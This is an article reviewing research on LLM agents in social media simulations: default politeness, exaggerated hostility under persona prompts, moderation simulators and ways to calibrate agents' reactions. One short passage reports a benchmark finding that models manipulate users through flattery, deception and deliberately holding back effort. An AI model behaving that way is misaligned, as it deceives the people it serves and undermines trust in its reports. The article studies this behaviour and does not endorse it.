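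On Twitter, 21.5% of ties among about 4,000 US legislators cross party lines. That corresponds to an E-I index of −0.57, so the real network is also divided, but far less than one in which almost no ties cross party lines. As a second benchmark, among people who followed politicians on Twitter in 2012, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals.

No version of the personas matched every benchmark. Without the love and hate lists, the agents felt about as strongly as the voters did but still followed almost no opponents. When the personas were cut enough for Democratic agents to follow opponents at a realistic rate, the agents' feelings about the parties were too mild. With these most reduced personas, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said in the questionnaire that they would follow an opponent, compared with 33% on Twitter. A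 researcher who checked only one of these measures could have judged any of several personas realistic.

The benchmarks are also only approximate. Legislators and people who follow politicians are probably more partisan than ordinary users, and the data come from an election campaign and the pandemic.

The party label contributed more to the caricatures than the word "hate" did. With complete personas, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. Removing the hate lists did not change these judgments, so the remaining statements were enough to produce a stereotype of a strong partisan.

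When Michailidis and colleagues removed the same statements only from the public biographies, the network hardly changed, so the agents weren't mainly reacting to each other's partisan profiles either. These results come from GPT-4o mini, an old model, but three other models gave similar results, including GPT-5.4 mini in a smaller run.

Making the personas richer didn't help. Adding "You love soccer" to half of them and "You hate soccer" to the rest left political division unchanged. The agents did divide over soccer, more so once the political statements were removed, but never as much as over politics.

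Michailidis and colleagues suggest that models give political statements more weight than the voters themselves would. An earlier version of the study, Michailidis and Santos (2026), *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, attributed the lack of cross-party ties, without hedging, to models treating persona statements as instructions. The later paper's caution is fairer, because neither version varied how much an agent cared about politics. A direct test would add "but you rarely think about politics" to "You are a strong Democrat".

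### Agents built from people's own tweets

A persona can also consist of a person's own writing, which avoids reducing them to a list of attitudes. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) built agents from 1,186 real users who had discussed the 2024 US election on X. Each agent replied to a post that its user had answered. One version of the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other contained the username, the bio and 30 of the user's tweets.

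About 5% of the users' real replies were toxic (scored above 0.6 on Perspective). Agents given only a political leaning wrote few toxic replies on all six models. Adding the tweets made toxic replies more common, and the two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, wrote more of them than people did.

Nudo and colleagues then compared each reply with the 30 tweets in its prompt. For a reply with toxicity t, the percentile is

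P(t) = (number of the 30 tweets with toxicity of t or less) / 30

If 24 of the 30 tweets are no more toxic than the reply, the reply is at the 80th percentile. Replies that matched the user's usual tone would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. They would reach 100 only about once in 31 times, because the reply and the 30 tweets would all be equally likely to be the most toxic.

In most cases, the toxicity of the agents' replies was centred above the 50th percentile of the tweets in the prompt. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were fairly consistently more toxic than the tweets they were imitating. An unusually large number of the Google models' replies were at the 100th percentile, meaning they were at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt.

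A reply can have a high percentile without being abusive. If all 30 tweets are friendly, a slightly curt reply scores 100. The users' real replies might also rank above 50, since people are often ruder in replies to provocative posts than in posts of their own. Nudo and colleagues don't report percentiles for the real replies, so some of the shift could come from the situation rather than exaggeration.

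Still, exaggeration is plausible because even a mostly polite user's history can contain a toxic tweet. If every user wrote toxic tweets at the average rate of 5%, about 79% of prompts with 30 tweets would contain at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). The real share is probably lower, because toxic tweets are concentrated among fewer users. But a model that copies the most striking tweet rather than a typical one would make many ordinary people sound angrier than they are.

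The agents also exaggerated politics. When DeepSeek's larger model imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral if the prompt contained only the users' leaning, but only 13% were neutral if it contained their tweets. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in people's.

In one example from the paper, an agent is angrier than the real user it plays, yet it shows the usual agreeableness by first agreeing with a post it should oppose. The post attacks people who refuse to vote for Biden. The real user objects and warns that voting for Biden means losing your rights. The agent replies, "Exactly! They're letting the radical left destroy everything we hold dear," and then calls "Sleepy Joe" a menace.

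### Prompts for an unpleasant personality

Researchers can also prompt for bad temper directly. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave agents high or low agreeableness using a standard list of adjectives. The low-agreeableness prompt began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and continued with "distrustful", "cold", "harsh" and "unsympathetic". Teams of three agents then wrote software, and another model sorted what they said into questions, suggestions, disagreements and acknowledgments.

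| Disagreements as a share of these | No personality prompt | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 1% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3% | 1% | 10% |

Three of the four models went from almost never disagreeing to disagreeing about half the time. Prompting for high agreeableness changed little, probably because the models were already about as agreeable as they could be.

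Keluskar and colleagues suspected that the insulting adjectives were responsible, so they tried describing the agents as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and preferring efficiency to diplomacy. GPT-4o and Grok-3, which had objected constantly with the insulting adjectives, went back to almost no disagreement, although a candid person surely objects sometimes. DeepSeek disagreed about as little as it had with the insulting adjectives.

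The candid description had a more moderate effect on decisions. GPT-4o agents haggling over a price accepted a deal 37% of the time without a personality prompt, 16% with the candid description and 1% with the harsh adjectives. This suggests that a persona can make an agent less accommodating without making it abusive, which is encouraging for simulations in which agents mostly vote. But the result may not carry over to voting, because an agent scrolling past a stranger's post lacks the obvious reason to refuse that haggling provides.

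The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how often disagreeable people would object in the same teams. It also tested only two of the nine available intensities. Prompts such as "slightly unkind" might produce agents that object only some of the time.

A prompt can also describe a person's life and let the model infer their temperament. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) did this with 275 personas, then measured their agreeableness with a questionnaire. Its examples of low agreeableness include a private equity partner who strips companies of their assets and a drug company executive who defends soaring prices. These people are callous about money but may still be pleasant in a comment section.

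### Villains who shout

Hostility can also be quiet. A user can flatter somebody and then mock them elsewhere, or start a rumour without insulting anybody. Tests with fictional villains suggest that models are bad at playing such people.

In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. An AI judge deducted points for anything out of character.

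| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists. Models had trouble portraying ordinary selfishness and did only slightly worse with malice. This matters for social media simulations because selfish users are surely far more common than villains.

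In one scene, Maeve, a scheming queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match in which she insults him and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". GLM-4.6 wrote a quieter exchange of hints and provocations. Yi and colleagues conclude that models often replace manipulation with shallow aggression, and suspect that safety training penalises deceit more than generic anger.

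Their scores support this only weakly. The average penalty was nearly the same for manipulative villains (3.39) and cruel ones (3.33), and higher for loyal ones (3.74). Francis Begbie, the violent and irritable thug in *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest villains, but his listed traits also include "manipulative". The claim about shouting therefore depends mostly on the researchers' reading of the scenes.

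Models can also manipulate subtly. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in longer conversations, found that the most common strategies were flattery, deception and deliberately holding back effort. Models also tended to influence users by being vague or shifting their perspective, without openly denying facts. If models can do this as assistants, they probably play villains crudely because of how they interpret the role, not because they lack skill.

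*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models still had difficulty playing villains. It compared 106 moral characters with 105 immoral ones. In scenes with several characters, all five models scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower when most of the characters were immoral.

The same study also compared a model before and after preference training with DPO. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The score for staying true to an immoral character fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while the score for moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. This fits the theory that preference training makes models agreeable, although GPT-4o did the scoring and could be biased against convincing villains.

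Besides shouting, models can fail at these roles by becoming too mild. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models stick to assigned roles, includes a menacing game character and checks whether it turns back into a helpful assistant. *ANIMASK* (2026) has models continue stories from books and scripts in which the characters' goals conflict. The most common ending is a standstill, in which the characters keep their goals but avoid any move they can't take back. A feud on a simulated social network could stall in the same way.

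### Mild by default, exaggerated on cue

Differences in the prompts explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the evidence that agents are too polite. Agents are mild when the prompt doesn't explicitly call for hostility. GPT-4o and Grok-3 almost never disagreed in software teams without a personality prompt, and agents that knew only a user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. The same models often exaggerate hostility when given an explicit cue, such as "very unkind" or an angry tweet to imitate.

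Training probably explains why agents are mild by default. The exaggeration is easier to explain by the prompt's wording. "You are very unkind" has no exceptions, so an agent that follows it literally is unkind to everybody, whereas an unkind person still has friends and isn't unkind all the time.

The persona agents on Reddit posts also had real comments to imitate, five each, but they stayed mild. This may be because the Reddit threads were about less political subjects, while Nudo and colleagues' examples came from people arguing about an election. The difference in models could also explain it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model calm and angry examples from the same users.

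### Ordinary users who sometimes lose their temper

Mixing mild agents with caricatures can produce the right average level of toxicity but the wrong distribution across users. Suppose a researcher wants 5% of replies to be toxic and makes 5% of the agents toxic in every reply. The total is right, but the other 95% of agents are never toxic, whereas most active users in Avalle and colleagues' data had been toxic at least once.

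Real people also direct their anger at particular targets. Suppose Marta is patient with nearly everybody, but half of her replies to people who defend parking in bus lanes are abusive. If a tenth of her replies go to such people, about 5% of all her replies are abusive. A polite persona would make her patient with them too, while the prompt "You are rude" would make her snap at somebody asking for the football score. Random rudeness, like random dislikes, would usually hit the wrong target.

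A persona could specify what sets somebody off. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, tried something like this with four simulated eight-year-old boys. Alex lashes out when he feels provoked, while Bailey is charming and hurts others only when he has something to gain. Casey switches between the two patterns, and David is peaceful. Fu put them through eight scenes, such as being pushed during an argument, in 1,920 runs with DeepSeek-V3. The aggressive boys behaved clearly differently from David, and the differences were stable across random seeds.

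That is better than a single adjective, but the personas almost contain the answers. Bailey's persona describes at length how he reacts to accidents, and even mentions a ball flying wild in a game. The experiment therefore shows that DeepSeek-V3 can follow detailed instructions about when to be aggressive, not that it can work out what would anger a particular child.

Somebody would first have to discover that parked cars make Marta angry. A survey is unlikely to include a question about them. Her past comments could reveal it, but only alongside the posts she was answering. Nudo and colleagues' prompts listed a user's tweets without that context, so a model could detect the user's anger but often not its cause.

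## What a too polite simulation gets wrong

How much the missing anger matters depends on the research question. Agents that never dislike anything might still show how a few accounts gain most of the followers, but they can't show how harassment starts.

### Which questions depend on hostility

Questions about reach and popularity depend on hostility least, because they are mostly about likes, shares and follows.

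Overly polite agents distort vote-based ranking more if the formula counts dislikes. Suppose a forum simulates removing its dislike button. If the agents never press the button, removing it changes nothing in the simulation, and the researcher concludes that the button doesn't matter. On a real forum where a quarter of the votes are negative, removing it could change what everybody reads.

Overly polite agents can distort the results of moderation studies. Because they write few toxic posts, every rule looks less necessary. They may also respond to warnings better than people do, which could make warnings look more effective than they are. On real news sites, users whose comments got bad votes went on to write worse ones, whereas an agreeable agent might improve.

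When outrage spreads, a small error at each step becomes a large one. Suppose each angry post provokes 0.9 more on average. One angry post then leads to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, counting itself. If agents respond to anger with anger a third less often, each angry post provokes only 0.6 more, and the total falls by three quarters, to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. These numbers are invented, but studies could compare their agents with simple models of this kind. According to *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), studies of hate speech with LLM agents seldom make this comparison.

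Harassment can vanish from a simulation whose agents are too polite. Suppose 20 hostile replies in a day are enough to drive somebody off a forum. If 500 people read a post that day and each has a 4% chance of writing a hostile reply, the average is 20. If agents are a tenth as likely to write one, the average is two, and 20 practically never happens, so a researcher would see no harassment.

A simulation could either understate or overstate polarization. Polite agents understate open hostility between political camps, but partisan personas can make agents avoid their opponents almost completely. These two errors could offset each other, producing a realistic level of division even though the agents behave unrealistically.

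### How many posts a moderation test needs

Here is an illustrative calculation. A moderation rule cuts toxic posts by 30%, and a researcher compares posts written without the rule with posts written under it. Each of these two groups, or arms, needs roughly this many posts:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two arms' toxicity rates, and d is the difference between them. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

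| Toxic posts without the rule | Toxic posts with the rule | p | d | Posts needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.0425 | 0.015 | About 2,900 |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 0.00425 | 0.0015 | About 30,000 |

Suppose 5% of people's posts are toxic but only 0.5% of the agents' posts are. A researcher plans for the human rate and collects 2,900 posts per arm. The agents will write about 15 toxic posts without the rule and about 10 with it. The chance of detecting the effect is about 14%, so the researcher will probably find no evidence for a rule that works.

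Simulating more posts can solve this problem, and it takes only computing time. The formula assumes that posts are independent, but posts by the same agent or in the same thread aren't, so the true requirement is higher in both rows. A larger sample also can't help if the rule affects agents differently from people.

### COSMOS, a simulator with toxic agents

*Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) introduces COSMOS, a simulator whose agents write toxic posts to make up for the shortage of them. The 30 agents run on an uncensored version of the open model SOLAR-10B. Each has demographic traits based on a US survey and a personality profile based on PANDORA, a collection of comments from about 10,000 Reddit users. They discuss subjects such as abortion and climate change.

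The uncensored model wasn't enough by itself to match the toxicity of real comments. The researchers tried three prompts and compared the toxicity scores of the simulated and real comments using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.37 with a prompt that didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 with one that explicitly permitted it, and 0.07 with one that told each agent to adjust its use of toxic language to its profile and the situation.

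COSMOS then generates every conversation twice, once without moderation and once with it. Both versions use the same random seed, so a text changes only if the agent's memory or the post it is answering has changed. In the moderated version, a text counts as toxic if it scores above 0.6 on Perspective. The agent that wrote it either gets a message, which stays in its memory, or loses its account after a set number of toxic texts. Some messages are the same for every agent, and the model writes others for a particular agent.

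These are the averages over five runs. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Moderation | Total toxicity | Texts lost | Average toxicity of remaining texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personal message, tone left to the model | −8% | 0% | −8% |
| Personal message, empathetic | −3% | 0% | −3% |
| Personal message, authoritative | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Ban at the second toxic text | −53% | 45% | −15% |
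| Ban at the third | −40% | 32% | −12% |
| Ban at the fifth | −23% | 16% | −8% |
| Ban at the ninth | −6% | 4% | −2% |

Bans work mostly by removing text, including harmless text. A personal message in a free tone lowered the average toxicity of the remaining texts about as much as a ban at the fifth offence, without removing any.

Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalized moderation works better, but their evidence is weak. The free-tone message passed the usual 5% significance test in only one of the five runs, and the authoritative one did no better than the standard message.

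COSMOS probably also exaggerates the effect of bans. If a ban removes the post an agent was going to answer, the agent writes nothing, but a real user might answer something else. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) shows this kind of compensation in a simulation of misinformation. When the researchers banned users during a run, the remaining users reshared more, so low-quality content fell less than when the researchers deleted the same users' content afterwards.

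COSMOS's agents resembled people in several comparisons, though some of these results are less impressive than they look. The agents' toxicity scores resemble Reddit's partly because the researchers chose the prompt to produce that resemblance. Disagreeable agents were more toxic, as disagreeable people are, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.32 for agents and −0.18 for people, so the agents seem to exaggerate their profiles. Toxic posts also tended to get toxic replies (a correlation of 0.39), but Fidone and colleagues give no human figure for comparison.

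None of these checks covers how users respond to moderation, which is what COSMOS was built to study. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge they still need to compare the agents' responses with people's. A moderator's message reaches an agent as part of its prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions may obey where a person would argue. COSMOS also has no likes or dislikes, so it can't be used to test a rule that hides posts with many dislikes.

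### Six changes to a platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested changes to the platform. Their 500 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, had personas based on a US election survey, and could post, repost and follow. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and the other half was popular posts from other accounts.

Three familiar problems appeared before the researchers changed anything. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The top 10% of users had at least three quarters of the followers. More partisan users also got slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09.

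| Change | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Show posts from outside the agent's network in order of time | Much more equal attention, but a stronger link between partisanship and attention |
| Show fewer widely reposted posts | Somewhat more equal attention |
| Show more posts from political opponents | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Cross-party follows rise to about 13% and partisans lose their advantage, but attention becomes less equal |
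| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change, apart from more follows and reposts |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may come from the basic architecture of social media, in which networks grow through "emotionally reactive sharing". Whether the agents' politeness undermines this explanation depends on which of the three problems is being explained.

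Unequal attention probably doesn't depend much on tone. If agents repost what they see, and popular posts are easier to see, those posts will become more popular even when the agents are very polite. But the paper's claim that this happens without recommendation algorithms is too strong, because the original feed already promoted popular posts. The Gini coefficient for followers is 0 when everybody has the same number and approaches 1 when one user has them all. It fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when the feed stopped promoting popular posts.

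The scarcity of cross-party follows depends heavily on the personas, as Michailidis and colleagues found when they removed partisan statements on the same simulated platform. This scarcity may also explain why showing agents more of their opponents' posts had so little effect.

The claim about emotional sharing has the weakest support. Its main evidence is the link between partisanship and attention, but the correlation is only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in followers. Partisanship also isn't the same as emotion. And the agents couldn't object to a post by disliking it or replying. On a real platform, an outrageous post can gain attention from people who hate it, but in the simulation it could spread only through agents willing to repost it.

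The missing hostility may also have made some of the changes look less useful than they would be. Favouring empathetic posts can't help much if most posts are already civil. Larooij and Törnberg call their results upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a real platform would, but the results are upper bounds only if agents respond to the changes at least as strongly as people do. Before making any changes, they found similar patterns with two other models, and they present the findings as a starting point for research.

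### Does the bias cancel out?

Researchers who compare two versions of a platform can reasonably argue that if the agents are equally too polite in both, subtracting one result from the other should remove the error. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* similarly argues that simplifying its agents and feeds affects absolute levels of engagement more than differences between conditions.

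The argument works if the bias adds a fixed amount. Let h₀ and h₁ be the shares of people who would upvote a post under the old and new designs, and let b be the agents' extra tendency to upvote:

(h₁ + b) − (h₀ + b) = h₁ − h₀

But a share can't exceed 100%, so this works only while the agents have room to move:

| | People | Agents, 20 points higher | Agents, 40 points higher with a limit of 100% |
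|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes under the old design | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Upvotes under the new design | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Effect of the change | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |

Agents that all upvoted the comment about library hours had reached this limit.

A bias can also be proportional. Suppose agents dislike posts a tenth as often as people do. A change that cuts people's dislikes from 20% to 10% would then cut the agents' from 2% to 1%. Dislikes halve in both cases, so the simulation gets the relative change right, but its drop is one percentage point instead of ten. If the bias were a fixed amount, the relative change would be wrong.

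Neither calculation helps if the bias changes with the condition. If people dislike 5% of polite posts and 25% of insulting ones, while agents dislike 1% of both, the agents' results contain no information about the effect of insults. Human data from one condition can show how large the bias is there, but the researcher needs data from at least two to learn whether it stays the same.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares the effects of adding news posts to simulated feeds with the results of a YouTube field experiment that recommended more news to people. Its agents saw feeds of 40 posts, with either two or four news posts added to each.

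| | Increase in news shown | Increase in news as a share of engagement or viewing | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |

The agents did well here, although their response was 18% weaker than people's in the last row, which is the closest match in the amount of news. The comparison supports the defence for interest in news but not for hostility, because it doesn't measure disapproval.

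The same study also contains a bias that didn't cancel out between conditions. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. Agents favoured the top posts in every condition, but this raised engagement with news more when the researchers moved the two added news posts to first and third place. Agents then engaged with news roughly seven times as often as when the same number of added posts appeared at random positions. The researchers warn that the size of this effect may come partly from how models process long prompts. Agreeableness could cause the same kind of error in a test of a new button for thanking other users. Agents would probably press the button too often, and comparing the results with a version without the button wouldn't remove that error.

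### What a simulation should show before anyone believes it

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers too often judge simulations by whether the conversations seem human. An agent can sound like a voter without making decisions as a voter would. They propose checking whether agents respond properly to incentives and constraints, whether deliberate changes to the simulated world have consistent effects, and whether comparisons still hold after changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing a prompt.

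The last of these checks, whether results stay the same when the prompt is reworded, is not enough on its own. Agents that upvote everything will pass it, even though their results are useless. The test of incentives would reveal the problem if it included a post the agents had good reason to dislike.

The stability of results is still worth checking because small details can change them greatly. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. When the researchers rewrote the same persona from prose into a bulleted list, cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents fell by 76 percentage points. The format made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An apparent effect of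 moderation could therefore depend on the layout of a prompt, and testing a single model might not reveal this.

Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation is used only to suggest a hypothesis, more when it is used to explain why something happens, and the most when it is used to recommend a policy. They also distinguish between changes that should affect the result and changes that shouldn't. Finding that a moderation rule works only on forums with many hostile users is a useful limit on the result, but if the rule works only when personas have bullet points, the result is an artefact.

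Researchers must also avoid writing the result they are testing for into the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 simulations and found that only three satisfied all six of its principles for valid experiments. In one fake news simulation, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

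This limits how researchers can correct for politeness. Zhou and colleagues would count it as a violation to make most agents highly aggressive in a study of the general population. If such agents produce a hostile forum, the researcher has learned only that the agents follow their prompts. COSMOS is less open to this objection because it fitted toxicity to real comments. But the overall level of toxicity is then an input to the simulation, so only what happens afterwards, such as the response to a ban, can count as a finding.

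The human data used for comparison should therefore cover the behaviour being studied. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) makes this one of its minimum standards, along with evidence from real people and results from repeated runs. A study of moderators' warnings, for example, should compare its agents with what real users wrote before and after a warning. A realistic share of toxic posts wouldn't be enough, because agents could match it and still respond to every warning with an apology.

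## Choosing the reaction before writing the words

Most agents use one language model both to choose a reaction and to write the reply. In a two-stage design, the simulator first decides whether an agent ignores, likes, dislikes or argues with a post, and a model writes text only if the agent argues. Researchers can then compare these decisions with real votes and correct them without changing how the agents write.

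### The two steps

The inputs are the agent's persona and memory, the post with its author and score, and anything else the simulator tracks, such as how angry the agent is. The output is a reaction, sometimes with text.

1. Estimate the probability that this user would ignore, like, dislike or argue with this post.
2. Draw one of the four at random, using those probabilities.
3. If the result is to ignore, like or dislike, record it and skip to step 5.
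4. If the result is to argue, tell a language model what to object to and how harshly, and have it write the reply.
5. Update the agent's memory and mood.

Suppose Marta reads a post against bus lanes, and step 1 gives her a 70% chance of ignoring it, 2% of liking it, 20% of disliking it and 8% of arguing. Only arguing requires text, so about 92 of 100 such encounters need none. Drawing the action at random from these probabilities is essential, because an agent that always took the most likely action would ignore every such post.

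Some recent simulators, including the one in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), still request an action and a message in a single reply. The action comes first in the requested format, so the model chooses it before writing the message, but the simulator can't correct the choice in between. In *MIDSim* (2026), an agent forms an intention and then selects its actions, which can include writing text.

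Choosing the reaction first doesn't make agents less agreeable if the same model makes the choice with the same bias. In *SimSpark* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 agents gave reasons for liking, following or replying before they acted. After a simulated World Cup final, fans of the two rival teams liked each other's posts and followed each other. When the researchers reversed the result, the losing fan was still angry two hours later, and the winning fan consoled him. Part of this harmony came from the personas, since one fan's profile called her mild-mannered, and SimSpark had no dislike button. Still, the example suggests that the decision needs a source of disapproval other than the model itself.

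### Rules and fitted models

The simplest method is to use fixed probabilities. In *twony* (Münker and Rettinger, 2025), a demonstration of how feeds affect emotions, preset probabilities determine whether an agent posts or replies. The program picks the post to answer at random from the top of the feed, and the language model only writes the text. The probabilities control how often agents speak, but an agent is as likely to answer a post it would love as one it would hate. Münker and Rettinger acknowledge that they haven't validated the agents against people, and suggest replacing the rules with models based on real behaviour.

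Logistic regression is a standard way to do that:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a user dislikes a post, and each x describes the user or the post, such as whether the post attacks the user's party. The researcher chooses a and the weights b so that the predictions best fit recorded votes. A language model can still help by reading the post and filling in the values of x. This approach is promising because, in the REFLEX benchmark, GLM-5.3 was much better at writing rules for the participants than at playing the participants itself.

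The data for this is hard to get. Vote records show who disliked a comment, but usually not who read it and scrolled past. A model fitted to these records can learn how votes divide into likes and dislikes, but not how often users ignore a comment. Researchers also need a platform's records of what each user saw.

Rules can also control most of the simulated population. *SocioVerse2* (2026) simulates a few hundred influential users with language models and the ordinary users with simple rules. The program scores the stance and intensity of each influential user's message, and the rules use those scores to determine how it affects everyone else. In another of the paper's simulations, replacing a rule with any of ten language models produced much the same outcomes, so a language model may add little to some decisions.

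### Correcting the rate

A researcher who wants to keep the model's own decisions can shift their probabilities instead. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose agents dislike 0.1% of posts and people dislike 10%. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so the necessary shift is

ln(0.1 / 0.9) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −2.20 − (−6.91) = 4.71

Adding 4.71 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 111 and gives the right average. Suppose this average comes from two equally common kinds of post, and people dislike 2% of one kind and 18% of the other.

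| | First kind of post | Second kind of post | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Agents that treat both alike | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same agents after the shift | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Agents that distinguish a little | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| The same agents after the shift | 5.3% | 14.3% | 9.8% |

The shift corrects the average dislike rate but doesn't make agents better at distinguishing the two kinds of post. Agents that treated both kinds alike still do, and they now dislike the first kind five times as often as people do. Agents that already distinguished a little keep the same ratio between the two odds, so their small difference becomes visible as dislikes become more common. A researcher could widen that difference by also multiplying the log-odds, but no such adjustment can create a distinction that the agents didn't already make.

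Very rare dislikes are also hard to measure. If researchers can't read the model's probabilities directly, they have to count dislikes over many runs. With a true rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs contain no dislikes. When the observed rate is zero, as it was when every agent upvoted the comment about library hours, the log-odds aren't finite, so they can't be corrected.

### Anger that builds up and fades

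A fixed rate also does not account for what has just happened to a user. Somebody who has read three insulting posts may be more likely to dislike the fourth, and some simulators represent this with an emotional state.

*S3* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) was an early version. Each agent was calm, moderately emotional or intensely emotional about an event. A language model updated this level after each message, with a prompt stating that emotions fade with time. The agent then forwarded the message, posted something new or did nothing. On data from a Chinese controversy over gender discrimination, the system correctly predicted users' next emotional level 71.8% of the time and their actions 66.2% of the time. In a debate about nuclear power, it correctly predicted their actions 69.5% of the time.

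The accuracy figures for actions are hard to judge without knowing how often each action occurred. The AUC scores for actions were 0.66 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Another limitation is that "intense" emotion covers both delight and fury, which lead to opposite reactions.

Newer systems track more than intensity. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, wanted to fix what they call "emotional amnesia", in which an agent that has just had an argument starts its next conversation as if nothing had happened. Their agents have three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal and the feeling of being in control. Conversations change these numbers, which otherwise fade towards zero:

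s(t + Δt) = s(t) · 2^(−Δt / 120)

Time is in minutes, so an emotion loses half its strength every two hours. The program turns the numbers into a description of the mood and adds it to the prompt.

In a two-stage design, the emotion could affect the decision directly. Suppose the log-odds that Marta dislikes a post are −3 + 2.5 × anger (the weights are invented), and an insult raises her anger to 0.8.

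| Time since the insult | Anger | Chance of a dislike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0.8 | 27% |
| 2 hours | 0.4 | 12% |
| 6 hours | 0.1 | 6% |
| Long afterwards | 0 | 5% |

Different emotions should last for different lengths of time and lead to different actions. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) lets researchers set how quickly each emotion fades. It also makes angry agents more likely to fight and frightened ones more likely to flee. On a forum, an angry agent might argue and a frightened one might scroll past.

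Fu, Chen and colleagues tested their agents in a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, not on a social network. Adding the emotional system raised GPT-5.2 agents' believability scores by 35% to 85%, depending on which of three language models judged them, but lowered GPT-4o mini agents' scores by 7% to 26%. The researchers suspect that the smaller model treats a description of its mood as an instruction to exaggerate it, much as agents do with personas that call them "very unkind". Using the emotion only to choose the reaction would avoid this, because the model that writes the text would never receive the description.

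The evidence for fading is mixed. In a test with Kimi K2, removing it lowered believability by 1.22 points out of 10 but made the emotions seem more appropriate, by 1.61 points. These directions follow the paper's discussion, because the table's caption describes the subtraction the other way round. All these scores measure how convincing a conversation seems, and Fu, Chen and colleagues didn't compare their agents' behaviour with real people's. The two-hour half-life is an assumption, although researchers could estimate one from how long users keep downvoting more than usual after somebody insults them.

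### Who did what to whom

A bad mood alone, like a persona that calls Marta rude, makes her dislike harmless posts as well as provocative ones. People sometimes take out their anger on bystanders, but they mostly react to what a post means for them.

Psychologists call this judgement appraisal. It covers who caused an event, whether they meant to, and whom it harmed. "The 14 was late again" and "the drivers on the 14 are lazy" both complain about Marta's bus, but only the second blames her. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a crowd simulation in which a language model judges each agent's situation and proposes a new emotional state. The program then moves the agent only part of the way towards that state, so one event doesn't completely change the agent's mood.

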